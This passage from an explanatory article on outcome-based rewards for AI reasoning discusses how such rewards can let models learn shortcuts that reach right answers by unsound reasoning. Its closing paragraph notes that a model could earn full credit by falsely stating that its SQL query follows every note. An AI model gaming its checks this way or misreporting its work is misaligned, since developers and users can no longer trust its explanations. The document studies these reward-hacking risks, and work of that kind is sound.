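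Using both checks rules out these two shortcuts but not the judge's own mistakes. A judge that compares formulas by appearance may well accept the first row of the table, because the formula is the same and only the type of number differs. If researchers then evaluate the trained model with the same judge, or a similar one, both the reward and the evaluation will wrongly count such statements as correct.

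### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 12/24 into 1/4. A check against an answer key gives the first calculation full reward, which is a false positive if the criterion covers the reasoning as well as the answer.

The answer key can be treated as an imperfect check on the reasoning. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning leads to an accepted answer, and β the probability that unsound reasoning does. The check's Youden index, as defined earlier, is α − β. If α is 0.95 and a flawed method succeeds 10% of the time, as it might on a question with a numerical answer, the index is 0.85. On a yes-or-no question, a flawed method might succeed half the time, which lowers the index to 0.45.

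*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that answer-based rewards can encourage sound reasoning. If sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to reach the right answer, outputs with sound reasoning get a higher average advantage under GRPO, so training makes them more common.

The argument has the same weakness as the theory of random verifier errors. β averages over every kind of unsound reasoning, but the model can learn a particular shortcut that gives the right answer on nearly all the training questions.

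Whether training appears to improve reasoning also depends on the measure. The 2025 paper counts a question as solved if at least one of K attempts has both a correct answer and sound reasoning, with a language model judging the reasoning. Another option is the share of correct answers that rest on sound reasoning. In this invented example, all questions are equally hard:

| | Before training | After training |
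|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, sound reasoning | 30% | 45% |
| Correct answer, unsound reasoning | 10% | 30% |
| Wrong answer | 60% | 25% |
| At least one of four attempts correct and sound | 76% | 91% |
| Share of correct answers with sound reasoning | 75% | 60% |

Training improved the model's reasoning, as the first measure shows, but it also made a correct answer less reliable evidence of sound reasoning, as the second shows. The first measure suits a developer who wants to know whether the model can solve a problem properly, and the second suits a user who sees one correct answer and wants to know whether to trust the explanation.

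Findings from 2026 show that a reward for correct outcomes doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, but they are based on different measures from the earlier findings. In Mendi and Bent's experiment, all three models rewarded only for correct decisions relied on the content of their reasoning less than the untrained model did. The experiment tested whether the reasoning influenced the decision, which is separate from whether the reasoning was logically valid, so the result doesn't contradict the 2025 claim.

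Zhu and Choi looked at whether their text-to-SQL model used the background notes that came with each question. One note defined "sodium-free" as containing no sodium, but the model's query counted recipes with a sodium value below 5. When the reward depended only on matching results, 8 of 33 failures on validation questions involved ignoring a note. After the researchers also required the model to restate each note as a requirement and check its query against that requirement, 1 of 23 failures did.

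These numbers are small, and they include only cases where ignoring the note led to a wrong result. If no recipe has a sodium value between 0 and 5, both queries return the same result, and execution match would reward the model for ignoring the definition.

The added requirement is also a proxy. The training program searches the model's text for the restated notes and the final checks, and reduces the reward if they are missing. It doesn't assess whether the checks are correct, so a model could earn full credit by writing that its query follows every note when it doesn't.
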